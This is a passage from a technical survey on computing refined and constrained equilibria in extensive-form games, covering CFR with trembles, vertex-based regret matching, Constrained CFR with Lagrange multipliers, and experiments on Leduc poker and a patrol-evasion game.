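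Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, avoid the inserted tremble by making beliefs part of the solution. They aim for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is a strategy pair together with a belief at every information set. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule at information sets that play can reach. At the others, their algorithm ranks the positions by plausibility and spreads belief evenly over the most plausible ones. Readers can therefore see the beliefs used to calculate the largest regret, which was about 0.01 in generated card games with payoffs of around 10.

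A player's own earlier choices can also give an information set zero probability. Beliefs there may be well defined, but the sequence form omits the player's plan. For example, if player 1 never checks a Queen in Kuhn poker, the sequence form doesn't specify how they would play after checking it. Ganzfried shows that in the stop-or-continue tree, the weight on continuing and the weight on continuing and then choosing well both shrink to zero with the trembles, while their ratio approaches 1, so a program must take the limit of the ratio rather than of the weights to keep the good second choice. Anyone who measures information-set regret should therefore store the action probabilities at each information set as well as the sequence weights.

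| Purpose | Concept | Change to the game | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect opponent | Nash equilibrium | None | Exploitability |
| Opponents who slip | Extensive-form perfect equilibrium | Minimum probability ε for every action, with ε shrinking to zero | Exploitability and largest or average information-set regret, with the beliefs stated |
| Budgets, risk limits, observed behaviour | Strategy-constrained Nash equilibrium | Smaller strategy sets, or prices ν on violations | Exploitability within the constraints, and the violation |
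| Boundedly rational players | Quantal response equilibrium | Entropy penalty with weight 1/λ | Gap of the regularised game |

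## Limits on single decisions, including fixed trembles

If a limit applies to one information set at a time, only the local regret minimiser in CFR has to change. In 2017 Farina and colleagues found a replacement that still uses regret matching+ but chooses between different options.

### Regret matching+ over the corners of the allowed set

Suppose a player can fold, call or raise, but may raise at most 30 per cent of the time. The allowed distributions form a polytope, a flat-sided set, with four corners, called vertices. Every allowed distribution is a weighted average of these vertices, so the player can treat them as four actions and choose weights for them. If w is the vector of weights and B is the matrix whose columns are the vertices, the player's actual strategy is x = Bw.

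Each round has four steps:

1. Give each vertex a weight in proportion to its regret total. If all totals are zero, play any allowed distribution.
2. Play x = Bw and observe the payoff of each action.
3. Compute the payoff of each vertex by averaging the action payoffs with that vertex's probabilities. Subtract the payoff of x to get the vertex's regret.
4. Add the regrets to the totals, and raise any negative total to zero.

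Let the player start with equal weights, which means folding and calling 42.5 per cent of the time each and raising 15 per cent. If folding then pays 0, calling 1 and raising 4, the starting strategy earns 1.025, and the first update looks like this:

| Vertex (fold, call, raise) | Payoff | Regret | New total | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −1.025 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −0.025 | 0 | 0 |
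| (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 1.2 | +0.175 | 0.175 | 1/6 |
| (0, 0.7, 0.3) | 1.9 | +0.875 | 0.875 | 5/6 |

The next strategy folds with probability 0.12, calls with 0.58 and raises with 0.30. Ordinary regret matching+, starting from uniform play, would have raised with probability 1.

The method works because payoffs are linear in the player's probabilities. Some vertex of the allowed set is therefore always a best choice in hindsight, so a player with low regret against every vertex has low regret against the whole set. With v vertices and payoffs in a range of width Δ, the average regret after T rounds is at most Δ√v/√T, which is the usual bound for regret matching+ with the number of vertices in place of the number of actions.

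Inside CFR, the local minimisers at all information sets use this rule. Farina and colleagues went through the original CFR proof and replaced each maximum over actions by a maximum over vertices, which gives

average regret ≤ Δ × |I| × √v / √T

where |I| is the number of the player's information sets and v is now the largest number of vertices at any of them. The average strategy obeys the limits exactly, since a weighted average of allowed distributions is itself allowed. Methods that put a price on violations, which limits across several information sets usually require, do not offer this.

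CFR+ updates the players in turn, so it also needs a property that Burch and colleagues identified: the updated local strategy must never do worse than the old one against the payoffs just seen. The vertex method has this property because it is ordinary regret matching+ applied to the payoffs of the vertices.

### When there are too many vertices

A single linear inequality at a decision with 20 actions does little harm, since it leaves at most 110 vertices. Limiting every action at once is worse. If a player has 20 actions and may play none of them more than 10 per cent of the time, each vertex plays ten actions with probability 0.1 each, which gives 184,756 vertices. The regret bound grows with the square root of the number of vertices, so the number of iterations it requires for a given accuracy is proportional to the number of vertices. Here it requires about 9,200 times as many iterations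 as for 20 unrestricted actions, and each iteration also has to update 184,756 regret totals.

With three actions, as in small poker games, lower and upper limits on every action produce at most six vertices, so the vertex method works well. In games with dozens of bet sizes, it works well only if the limits are few or have a special form.

The method works on one information set at a time because the polytope for a whole game has exponentially many vertices.

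Later work avoids listing the vertices. The decomposition theorem that Farina and colleagues proved in 2018 allows any local regret minimiser on any closed convex set, and so also confirms the 2017 method. One option is online gradient descent, which moves the current distribution a small step towards the better actions and then replaces the result with the nearest allowed distribution. If each action has a lower and an upper limit, the nearest distribution is found by subtracting the same number from every entry and clipping each entry to its limits, with the number chosen so that the entries add up to 1. Gradient descent also handles rounded sets, which have infinitely many vertices, such as all distributions within a fixed distance of an observed one.

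The other result concerns multiplicative weights, an algorithm that gives each option a weight and multiplies it after every round by a factor that is smaller the worse the option did. Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, showed how to run it over a huge set of vertices without listing them, provided that the vertices consist of zeros and ones. The 10 per cent cap fits after multiplying all probabilities by ten, because each vertex is then a set of ten chosen actions. The loss of such a set is the sum of its members' losses, so its weight is a product with one factor per member. Let f₁, …, f₂₀ be the factors of the actions and E(j, k) the total weight of all sets of k actions chosen from the first j. Then

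E(j, k) = E(j − 1, k) + fⱼ × E(j − 1, k − 1)

and about 200 such steps give the total for all 184,756 sets. One more total per action is enough to recover the strategy. The regret bound then depends on the logarithm of the number of vertices, which is about 12 here.

Farina and colleagues used this trick mainly on whole game trees, to run multiplicative weights over all complete plans in time proportional to the size of the tree. It does not carry over directly to games with trembles, because their extreme strategies contain products like 0.99 × 0.01 where the trick requires zeros and ones.

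Both alternatives have better worst-case bounds than regret matching+ when there are many vertices, but they require choosing a step size. Regret matching tends to do better in practice. *Regret Circuits* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) states that regret matching and regret matching+ outperform theoretically superior minimisers such as Hedge, another name for multiplicative weights. The 2017 method therefore remains the natural choice when there are few vertices.

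### The special case of trembles

Selten's trembles set a minimum probability p(a) for every action a. The minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder

τ = 1 − Σ over a of p(a)

is the probability that the player can still distribute freely. Each vertex gives all of τ to one action and only the minimum to the others. With three actions the matrix of vertices is

```
        | τ + p₁    p₁        p₁     |
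B   =   |   p₂    τ + p₂      p₂     |
        |   p₃      p₃      τ + p₃   |
```

With a tremble of 0.01 for every action, τ is 0.97, the diagonal entries are 0.98 and the others are 0.01. The allowed set is a slightly smaller copy of the set of all distributions, so it has one vertex per action. The CFR bound is therefore the same as without trembles, Δ × |I| × √n / √T with n actions, but it applies to regret in the perturbed game.

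Multiplying B by the weights gives the rule for the next strategy. If [r]⁺ is the vector of positive regret totals and Σ[r]⁺ their sum, then

x = p + τ[r]⁺ / Σ[r]⁺

Every action gets its minimum, and regret matching+ shares out the rest.

The regrets need a correction, because the totals belong to the vertices and CFR computes regrets for single actions. Let φ(a) be the ordinary regret of action a, its payoff minus the payoff of x. The vertex that favours a plays a with extra probability τ and every action with its minimum, so its regret is τφ(a) plus the sum of all p(b)φ(b). In vector form, the update is

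r ← [r + τφ + 1(pᵀφ)]⁺

where 1 is a vector of ones. The correction pᵀφ is a single number that the program adds to every total. It needs no further pass through the game tree, so an iteration costs practically the same as in CFR+.

The correction restores the geometry on which regret matching rests. The proof for the ordinary rule uses the fact that the new regrets, weighted by the current mix, sum to zero. Under trembles the weights w = [r]⁺/Σ[r]⁺ differ from the strategy x, and the sum of w(a)φ(a) is usually positive, because the forced trembles make x earn less than w. The correction pᵀφ is then negative and brings the weighted sum of the new regrets back to zero. The update also has a simpler reading, since a little algebra shows that

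τφ(a) + pᵀφ = τ × (payoff of a − payoff of w)

The right-hand side is τ times the ordinary regret of a player who plays w and never trembles. Constant factors don't affect regret matching, so the local minimiser at each information set works as if there were no trembles there. Trembles still change the payoffs used by the minimiser. The opponent's trembles give weight to positions that would otherwise have none, and the player's own later trembles lower the value of risky continuations.

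Todd Neller and Marc Lanctot proposed in a 2013 tutorial that a player in CFR should make a random move with small probability at every information set, but they did not establish which kind of equilibrium this would produce. Farina and colleagues later connected the idea to EFPE by identifying the result as a Nash equilibrium of Selten's perturbed game.

In *Regret Circuits*, Farina and colleagues proved a general rule of which the tremble update is a special case. A regret minimiser for one set also works for that set's image under an affine map (a linear map followed by a shift), if the program translates each payoff back before passing it to the minimiser and maps each decision forward before playing it. The trembling player's set is the image of the ordinary one under w → p + τw. A companion rule covers the set of all mixtures of points from two smaller sets. One minimiser runs on each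 smaller set, and a third chooses the weights of the two. The total regret is at most the third minimiser's regret plus the larger of the other two regrets. The vertex method is the extreme case in which every smaller set is a single point.

### The entry game with a tremble of 0.01

In the entry game with a minimum probability of 0.01 on every action, τ = 0.98. When both players started at 50–50 and player 1 updated first, player 2 never learned to take 5 under plain CFR.

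Player 1 gets 0 from staying out and −3 from entering, so the 50–50 mix is worth −1.5 and the regrets are +1.5 for staying out and −1.5 for entering. The two minimum probabilities are equal and the regrets cancel, so the correction is zero. The new total for staying out is 0.98 × 1.5 = 1.47, the total for entering is 0, and player 1 now enters with probability 0.01.

Player 2's counterfactual values have a weight of 0.01, so "take 1" is worth 0.01, "take 5" is worth 0.05, and the 50–50 mix is worth 0.03. The regrets are −0.02 and +0.02, and the correction is again zero. The total for "take 5" becomes 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, while the total for "take 1" stays at 0. Regret matching depends only on the proportions between the totals, not their size, so player 2's next strategy is (0.01, 0.99).

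The correction matters in the second round. Player 2 earns 0.0496, while pure "take 5" would earn 0.05, which leaves an ordinary regret of 0.0004 for "take 5". Player 2 cannot reduce this regret because the rules force it to play "take 1" 1 per cent of the time. Without the correction, the total for "take 5" would keep growing by a fixed amount every round, and player 2 would take longer to change strategy if the payoffs changed. With the correction, the update is 0.98 × 0.0004 − 0.000392 = 0. Player 1's update is also zero, so the strategies stop changing.

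These strategies are the equilibrium of the perturbed game, and their exploitability in the original game is 0.05. Player 2's information-set regret is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, compared with 2 for the 50–50 plan that plain CFR left in place. The average strategy is more exploitable because it includes the 50–50 start. With equal weights, its exploitability after T rounds is 0.05 + 2.45/T.

### The 2017 experiments on Leduc poker

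Farina and colleagues tested CFR+ with trembles on Leduc hold'em, a small benchmark poker game. The deck has two copies of each rank. Each player antes one chip and gets a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card, and a second round of betting follows. At the showdown, a player whose card pairs with the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. They used the standard game with three ranks, Leduc 3, and a larger one with five, Leduc 5. Ren and colleagues count 288 information sets in Leduc 3 and 780 in Leduc 5.

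The trembles were the same for every action and took the values 0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. The comparison algorithms, CFR+ and the excessive gap technique, ran without trembles. The excessive gap technique, a method from convex optimisation, needs more passes through the game tree per iteration, so the algorithms were compared by number of passes rather than iterations.

The first measure was exploitability in the original game. It fell along almost the same curve for every version of CFR+, with or without trembles. Once a version with trembles had solved its own perturbed game, its exploitability in the original game stopped falling.

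The second measure was the largest regret at any information set. A player could give up at most 23 at one information set. In Leduc 5, CFR+ and the excessive gap technique, both without trembles, ended two orders of magnitude worse on this measure than CFR+ with well-chosen trembles. In Leduc 3, the excessive gap technique was also two orders of magnitude worse, and plain CFR+ was more than one order of magnitude worse. The exploitability of both kept falling, so this is the same failure as in the entry game, on a larger scale.

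With trembles of 0.1 and 0.05, the largest regret fell quickly and then levelled off at a fairly high value. With a tremble of 0.001, it fell slowly at the information sets that play rarely reaches. Trembles of 0.005 to 0.01 worked best.

These results are from 2017 and cover two small games. The best range depends on how deep the game is, how long the solver runs and how much exploitability the user will accept, so the range found here is a starting point for tuning in other games.

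### Why large and small trembles both fail

A large tremble sets a floor under exploitability, and a short argument bounds its height. Take a player's best reply in the original game and make it obey the trembles by giving every other action the minimum ε. With n actions, the player now slips at any one decision with probability (n − 1)ε. Over d decisions a slip happens with probability at most d(n − 1)ε, and it costs at most the whole payoff range Δ. An equilibrium of the perturbed game leaves nothing to gain for replies that obey the trembles. In the original game its exploitability is therefore at most

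(d₁ + d₂) × (n − 1) × ε × Δ

where d₁ and d₂ are the largest numbers of decisions the two players can face in one play. For the entry game with ε = 0.01 this gives 0.1, twice the true value of 0.05. The floor is proportional to the tremble in this bound, so a user who wants a tenth of the exploitability needs about a tenth of the tremble.

Small trembles slow learning deep in the game tree. Ren and colleagues point out that in a game of depth d, the probability of reaching a branch can fall to ε^d. With ε = 0.001, a branch that takes three trembles to reach has a probability of one in a billion. Counterfactual values are weighted by the opponent's part of this probability, so the regrets at information sets on such a branch become tiny and the regret totals there hardly change.

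Tiny regrets do harm only when the scale of regrets changes during the run, because regret matching ignores the scale of payoffs. In the entry game, a regret of 0.02 was enough to fix player 2's plan in one update. Early in a run, players try every action, and an information set receives large regrets that reflect poor early strategies. Later the opponent stops choosing to go there, and new regrets of order ε have to offset accumulated regrets of order 1.

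The game with two doors shows how long this takes. Player 2's better reply is Right against a south entrant but Left if both doors are equally likely. Suppose player 1 enters by the south door half the time in the first round. Player 2's regret total for Right rises to about 0.5, and the total for Left stays at 0. From the next round on, player 1 stays out and reaches each door only by trembling, with probability ε. Left earns 6ε per round and Right earns 4ε, so under regret matching+ player 2 needs about 1/(2ε) rounds to abandon Right completely. If player 1 had to tremble twice to reach a door, it would take about 1/(2ε²) rounds.

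| Tremble ε | Exploitability (entry game) | Largest information-set regret (entry game) | Rounds to correct the early error, one slip deep | Rounds to correct it, two slips deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | about 6 | about 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 50 | about 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | about 500 | about 500,000 |

The average strategy has a similar problem, because it weights each iteration's strategy by the player's own probability of playing towards the information set. If a player starts at 50–50 and afterwards goes there only with a tremble of 0.001, the first iteration counts as much as the next 500 together. CFR+ also weights iteration t by t, which reduces the 500 iterations to about 30. If the path requires several of the player's own trembles, the old strategies weigh far more.

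In 2025, Ren and colleagues got results consistent with those from 2017. They ran their own variant of CFR, which returns the last iterate, with fixed trembles of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 on seven games, the largest with almost 35,000 information sets. With 0.1, the largest information-set regret fell fast but exploitability stayed high. With 0.001, the regret fell slowly, and in a small version of the bidding game Goofspiel the algorithm made no progress. A tremble of 0.01 worked best overall. Starting with a large tremble and shrinking it during the run could avoid this trade-off, as Farina and colleagues proposed in 2017. But shrinking the tremble enlarges the set of allowed strategies while the algorithm runs, and their proof assumes a fixed set.

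### A first-order method for the same perturbed game

The excessive gap technique can also solve the perturbed game itself. Yurii Nesterov published it in 2005 as a first-order method, one that uses only payoffs and their gradients. In a game, a tiny change in the opponent's strategy can make a best response jump from one action to another. The technique therefore adds a penalty to each player's best-response problem so that the response changes smoothly, then shrinks the two players' penalties alternately. Over T iterations, the distance to equilibrium falls at a rate of 1/T, compared with a guarantee of 1/√T for CFR.

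For game trees, a common penalty is dilated entropy, which makes the smoothed response at each information set a logit choice. This penalty is built for the full set of strategies. Kroer and colleagues adapted it in 2017 by applying the entropy to (x − ε)/(1 − nε), which stretches the trembling player's smaller set back to full size. At a single decision with action values g and penalty weight μ, the smoothed response becomes

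x = ε + τ × logit(τg/μ)

where logit(v) is the distribution with probabilities proportional to exp(v(a)), and τ = 1 − nε. The form is the same as in the CFR update, with a logit choice in place of regret matching.

Their main theorem bounds the number of iterations needed to come within δ of an equilibrium of the perturbed game. The bound is

max|A| × M₁ × M₂ × 2^((d₁ + d₂)/2 + 2) × log m / δ

Here max|A| is the largest entry of the payoff matrix, Mᵢ is the largest number of information sets that player i can reach with one pure strategy, dᵢ is now the depth of player i's own decision tree and m is the largest number of actions. The bound does not depend on the tremble size, so the guarantee is as good as for the original game. According to Kroer and colleagues, this was the first such result for a first-order method and an equilibrium refinement. However, the bound grows exponentially with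 depth, and the penalty weights from the theory are too cautious in practice. In their experiments, Kroer and colleagues instead tried five overall weights and kept the one that did best in the first 20 iterations without trembles.

The bound also applies to the distance to equilibrium in the whole perturbed game, so it does not solve the problem of rarely reached information sets. In the entry game with ε = 0.01, player 2's two action values are 0.01 and 0.05. With a penalty weight of 1, the smoothed response chooses the action that pays 5 with probability 0.51. This probability reaches 0.97 only when the weight has fallen to about 0.01. The penalty must be small relative to the reach probability before the plan improves.

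On Leduc 5, the results were close to those for CFR+ with trembles. The trembles hardly changed the speed of convergence until exploitability levelled off, the largest information-set regret was about two orders of magnitude lower than without trembles, and trembles of 0.005 to 0.01 again worked best. Each of the two 2017 studies compared its own method with trembles against the other method without them, so they do not show which is better for the perturbed game. Ren and colleagues later ran both methods with trembles of 0.001, and neither reduced the largest information-set regret much except in Kuhn poker.

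## Limits that span several decisions

Budgets and risk caps usually link several information sets, so CFR's local regret minimisers cannot enforce them. Suppose again that player 1 in Kuhn poker may open with a bet on at most 30 per cent of all deals. Capping the betting probability at 30 per cent for each card would satisfy this limit but rule out many other strategies that also satisfy it. The three cards are equally likely, so the limit only requires the three betting probabilities to add up to at most 0.9. Player 1 could, for example, bet the King 90 per cent of the time and never bet the other cards. The best division depends on how much a bet gains with each card, which changes with the opponent's strategy.

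Without limits, there is always a best response that picks a single action at each information set, and one sweep from the leaves to the root finds it. The budget can make it best to mix actions, for example by betting the King exactly 90 per cent of the time. Whether betting more often is worthwhile depends on how much of the budget the other decisions use.

Some budgets are easier to handle because they apply to each play of the game instead of the average over many plays. Under a rule of at most two raises per hand, players with perfect recall know how often they have raised, so the game tree can leave out the third raise, and ordinary CFR applies. *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs* (2024) uses the same idea for games that move between states over time. It adds each player's remaining budget to the state, and the learned strategy stays within the budget almost surely.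 A limit on a probability, such as a 10 per cent risk of failure, cannot be enforced by removing an action, because no particular action breaks it.

Such limits belong in the sequence form. Suppose player 1 may "check, then call" with the Queen at most a quarter of the time. In behavioural terms, the probability of checking times the probability of calling must not exceed 0.25. Always checking and calling a quarter of the time satisfies this, and so does checking a quarter of the time and always calling. But the midpoint, 0.625 for each, gives 0.39. The allowed set is not convex, which is a problem for a method that outputs an average. In the sequence form, the limit is a cap of 0.25 on one entry, and every average of allowed strategies respects it. Davis and colleagues therefore define the constraint functions fₖ on the sequence-form strategy x. The betting budget becomes

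f(x) = (x(J, bet) + x(Q, bet) + x(K, bet))/3 − 0.3

### Constrained CFR, step by step

Constrained CFR, the method of Davis and colleagues, solves the problem with prices on violations:

max over x, min over y and ν ≥ 0, of xᵀAy − Σₖ νₖfₖ(x)

where each multiplier νₖ is a price per unit of violation. If x violates a constraint, an unlimited price makes the payoff arbitrarily bad. If x satisfies every constraint, no positive price can lower the payoff. When at least one strategy satisfies all the constraints, this problem is therefore equivalent to the original one. The right prices are unknown at the start, so a third regret minimiser learns them alongside the two players' strategies. One iteration has six steps:

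1. Update player 2's strategy by ordinary CFR against player 1's last strategy. The prices play no part, because the constraints concern only x.
2. Add αₜfₖ(x) to each price νₖ, where x is player 1's last strategy and αₜ is a step size. The price rises if x violates the constraint and falls if x leaves some slack.
3. Clamp each price to the interval from 0 to β, a cap that the user chooses.
4. Go through player 1's information sets from the leaves to the root. Compute the counterfactual value of each action as in CFR, using the penalised values of later information sets, and subtract Σₖ νₖ∂fₖ/∂x(I, a).
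5. Average the penalised action values under player 1's current strategy to get the value of the information set. Compute the regrets from it, add them to the totals and choose the next strategy by regret matching.
6. Update the plain averages of both players' sequence-form strategies.

The fourth step is the only one that changes CFR's sweep through the tree. For the betting budget, the partial derivative is 1/3 for each opening bet and 0 for every other action, so a Lagrange multiplier of 0.6 lowers the value of betting by 0.2 with every card. Each of the three local minimisers responds separately. If a bet with the King gains more than 0.2 and a bet with the Jack gains less, the budget is used for bets with the King. A multiplier on "check, then call" lowers the value of calling at the later decision, and the sweep passes this reduction up to the opening move, which lowers the value of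 checking too.

If a constraint is curved, its derivative depends on the current strategy, so the penalty is a straight-line approximation at that strategy. Because the constraint is convex, regret under the approximation is never smaller than regret under the true penalty, so low regret under the approximation means low regret under the true penalty.

The theorems add up the three regrets as if all updates in a round were simultaneous, but the published algorithm updates player 2, the Lagrange multipliers and player 1 in turn. Burch and colleagues found and closed the same gap for CFR+.

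### The entry game with a minimum entry rate

Suppose player 1 in the entry game must enter with probability p of at least 0.2, so f(x) = 0.2 − p. The derivative with respect to "enter" is −1, so the multiplier ν is added to the payoff for entering. When player 2 takes 5, entering is worth ν − 5 and staying out is worth 0. Player 1 stays out if ν is below 5 and always enters if ν is above 5, so the right multiplier is 5. This is also the rate at which player 1's payoff falls as the required entry probability rises, so raising that probability by 0.01 lowers the payoff by 0.05.

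Changes in the price produce the entry rate of 0.2. A fixed price of 5 would not, because at that price every entry rate is equally good. The table shows a run that starts with both players at 50–50 and a price of 0, with a step size of 1 and a cap too high to matter.

| Iterations | Price ν | Player 1's entry probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | rises from 0 to 9.8 | 0 |
| 51–52 | 10, then 9.7 | 0.5, then 0.97 |
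| 53–62 | falls from 8.9 to 1.7 | 1 |
| 63–65 | falls from 0.9 to 0.05 | 0.83, 0.46, 0.17 |
| Average over 1–65 | 4.9 | 0.199 |

The price passes 5 at iteration 27, but the regret total for entering is about −62 by then, and the price overshoots to 10 while that total climbs back toward zero. Player 1 either never enters or always enters in 60 of the 65 iterations. Even so, Player 1's average strategy and the average price are both almost exactly right.

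In each iteration, the multiplier rises by at least α times the violation, unless the cap stops it. If the multiplier starts at 0 and the cap never stops it, the violations up to iteration T add up to at most νₜ/α, where νₜ is the latest multiplier, so the average violation is at most νₜ/(αT). If the multiplier stays bounded without the cap, this average goes to 0 as T grows.

With a cap of β = 2, the multiplier reaches 2 at iteration 11 and stays there. Entering is then worth −3, so player 1 never enters and the average violates the constraint by 0.2. Any cap above 5 eventually gives an average entry rate of 0.2, but a cap just above 5 takes many more iterations. With a cap of 5.1, entering gains only 0.1 per iteration once the multiplier reaches the cap, and player 1 first enters after about 650 iterations. With a cap of 8, player 1 first enters at iteration 54.

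### Guarantees on payoff and violation

The guarantees include R(T), the average regret of the Lagrange multiplier updates relative to the best fixed multipliers between 0 and β. With a constant step size of β/(G√T), where G is the largest absolute value of any constraint function, R(T) is at most βG/√T. As before, Δ is the range of payoffs and n is the largest number of actions at an information set. There are k constraints, and F bounds the sum of the absolute partial derivatives of any one of them. M is a constant that depends on the game; it is at most the number of information sets and in many games is closer to the square root of that number.

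Davis and colleagues first bound the exploitability within the constraints:

exploitability within the constraints ≤ 4(Δ + kβF)M√n/√T + 2R(T)

The bound covers the sum of the two players' gains, not half of it. The second theorem bounds the violation of each constraint for any cap β:

fₖ(x̄) ≤ R(T)/β + (Δ + 2kβF)M√n/(β√T) + Δ/β

The last term, Δ/β, does not shrink with T. Player 1 can gain at most the whole payoff range Δ by violating the constraints, and at the cap each unit of violation is penalized by β, so a total violation above Δ/β would lose more than it gains. In the entry game, Δ is 5, so for β = 2 the term is 2.5. This gives no guarantee, because the violation can never exceed 0.2. To guarantee a violation below 0.01 with this theorem, β would have to be at least 500.

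The third theorem removes the leftover if β is larger than the right multiplier νₖ* for every constraint:

fₖ(x̄) ≤ R(T)/(β − νₖ*) + 2(Δ + kβF)M√n/((β − νₖ*)√T)

In the entry game, any β above 5 is enough. The factor 1/(β − νₖ*) explains the slow start when the cap β is 5.1. For β = 10, the violation bound is about 10/√T, which guarantees a violation of at most 0.01 only after a million iterations. In the run above, the violation was still 0.2 after 50 iterations but was 0.001 after 65.

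This theorem requires a finite multiplier, which may not exist. Suppose that entering gave player 1 a payoff of 1, and that a rule against entering were written as p² ≤ 0, where p is the probability of entering. With the penalty, player 1 would maximise p − νp² and enter with probability 1/(2ν), which is positive for every finite multiplier ν. If the same rule were written as p ≤ 0, a multiplier of 1 would be enough. Slater's condition guarantees a finite multiplier. It requires a strategy that satisfies all constraints and leaves some slack in each nonlinear one. Linear constraints require no slack, so caps and minimums in sequence form always have finite multipliers if some strategy satisfies them all.

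If the user can accept a small violation, the second theorem gives a suitable β. Otherwise, Davis and colleagues recommend running the algorithm with some β and checking the average Lagrange multiplier. If it is close to β, the cap is too low, so the user doubles it and runs the algorithm again. In the entry game, the average multiplier settles at 2 when β = 2, at 4 when β = 4, and near 5 when β = 8. Starting with a very large β would avoid repeated runs, but a larger β widens the range of penalised payoffs at every information set and so worsens the bound on exploitability.

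These rates are of order 1/√T, while accelerated first-order methods could solve the same Lagrangian problem at a rate of 1/T. Davis and colleagues still preferred CFR because it works with sampling, does well in practice and scales better with the size of the game. The best bound they cite for an accelerated method grows in the worst case with |I|² × 2ᵈ, where d is the depth of the tree. They also expect the faster variants of CFR to handle constraints without modification.

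### The transit game

The main test was the patrol game, in which the constraint caps the probability that the patroller ends away from base. The evader has 2w + 4 time steps to cross a grid of 2w by w cells. Players can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and each move fails with probability 0.1. The evader loses 1 for each meeting with the patroller, gains 1 for escaping and loses 0.02 for every time step before escaping. The patroller's payoffs are the opposite. Players observe only their own positions and actions.

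To keep the strategies small, Davis and colleagues let players remember only their position and the time, not their route. This breaks perfect recall, which the usual CFR proof assumes. In *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012) proved that CFR still works in what they call well-formed games, where players forget only details that make no difference to what follows. In one of their examples, a dice version of poker, players remember the sum of their two rolls but not the first roll. Situations with the same sum have the same continuations, payoffs and chance probabilities, and the opponent cannot tell them apart. The transit game is also well-formed, and the probability of ending away from base is still linear in the sequence form because it is a sum over routes.

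Davis and colleagues ran Constrained CFR for 100,000 iterations on a 16 by 8 grid with 20 time steps (w = 8), using a range of risk limits, and compared the results with exact solutions from a linear program. In every case, the risk was within 0.001 of the limit and the exploitability was within 0.001 of the linear program's. They used a constant step size of 1 and found that the Lagrange multipliers did not need an upper bound.

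Constrained CFR's speed advantage over the linear program grew with the size of the game. At w = 6, where a strategy has about 6,000 numbers, Constrained CFR could already be much faster for a small loss of precision. From w = 8 it was clearly faster at a precision of 0.001. At w = 10, where a strategy has about 25,000 numbers, the linear program took more than ten times as long as the high-precision runs of Constrained CFR. The linear program was solved to a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, but relaxing this made it slower. The comparison covers only one simplex solver on one kind of game, and the w = 10 game is small next to the poker games that CFR handles. The gap would probably widen in larger games, but this was not tested.

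The comparison left out double oracle methods, the fastest earlier methods for this game. These methods start with a few strategies for each player and repeatedly add best responses, which take little computation to find when some best response needs no randomisation. Under a risk cap, the best response may have to randomise, and finding it requires solving a linear program about as large as the one for the whole game.

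### Constraints from partly hidden poker hands

In their second experiment, Davis and colleagues put the constraints on the opponent, using confidence intervals from recorded poker hands. A model built only from showdowns would be biased, because the opponent folds weak cards without showing them.

The intervals avoid this bias because they cover only frequencies that a player can observe. Suppose the player holds a Queen and the opponent folds to a bet in 40 of 100 such hands. The folded cards are unknown, but the probability of folding, summed over the possible cards, should be near 0.4. A Wilson score interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, gives lower and upper bounds on this sum. The probabilities of the deal and of the player's own actions are known, so both bounds are linear constraints on the opponent's sequence-form weights. Similar bounds apply to each showdown,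 where all the cards are visible.

These frequencies determine how much any counter-strategy earns against the opponent. After a fold, the payoff does not depend on the cards, so the total frequency over the opponent's hands is enough. At a showdown, the data give the frequency of each pair of hands. The computed counter-strategy therefore approaches a best response to the real opponent, provided that the recording player sometimes plays towards every part of the game.

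The test used Leduc hold'em. The opponent played an equilibrium of a simplified game in which players cannot tell a Jack from a Queen and, after the shared card, distinguish only a pair from no pair. The data came from a probe strategy that chose at random among all actions except folding. Constrained CFR then ran for 10⁶ iterations with a step size of 1000/√t, which brought it within 0.001 of convergence. Each point is an average over ten runs.

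With 99 per cent confidence intervals, the counter-strategies earned more than an equilibrium strategy after fewer than 100 observed games on average, and in every run after fewer than 200. Lower confidence levels, which give narrower intervals, did worse and varied more when there were few games, but improved faster as data accumulated. At every confidence level, the payoff approached that of a best response. The opponent in this test never changed strategy, and the payoffs exclude any losses by the probe strategy during data collection.

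### Constraints that conflict

Each confidence interval is calculated separately, so there may be no strategy that satisfies all of them. In the Leduc experiments, the constraints usually conflicted slightly. Suppose that one set of records for the entry game implies p ≥ 0.2 and another implies p ≤ 0.1. The two constraint functions, 0.2 − p and p − 0.1, always add up to 0.1. With a step size of 1, the sum of their Lagrange multipliers therefore rises by at least 0.1 per iteration whatever player 1 does, and it would grow forever without a cap.

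Capping each multiplier at β solves this, because the problem is then equivalent to one without multipliers, in which player 1 maximises the payoff minus β times the total violation. Davis and colleagues prove that the total violation approaches the smallest possible total, to within the same Δ/β, and that the strategies are close to optimal among those that reach this smallest total. In the example, every p from 0.1 to 0.2 has a total violation of 0.1. Player 1 loses money by entering, so with β above 5 player 1 enters with probability 0.1 and violates only the first constraint.

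A user who would rather spread the violation can instead cap the sum of the multipliers, which minimises the largest violation. Player 1 would then enter with probability 0.15 and miss both constraints by 0.05. *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2022) uses multipliers of this kind in a related problem, where a mediator recalculates its recommendations during play. Its multipliers add up to 1, so they identify the largest violation of the safety constraints, and the new recommendations are safe exactly when that violation is zero.

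The rule for doubling β also fails when constraints conflict. In the example, the multiplier on p ≥ 0.2 stays at its cap β however large β gets, so the doubling never stops. If raising β no longer reduces the violation, the constraints likely conflict. In games small enough for a linear program, the user can check this by searching for a strategy that meets all the constraints.

### Feasible strategies throughout the run

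Constrained CFR doesn't guarantee that the strategies it plays along the way satisfy the constraints, and they may violate one badly, as in the entry game. In *Regret Circuits*, Farina and colleagues also describe a method that keeps every strategy within the constraints.

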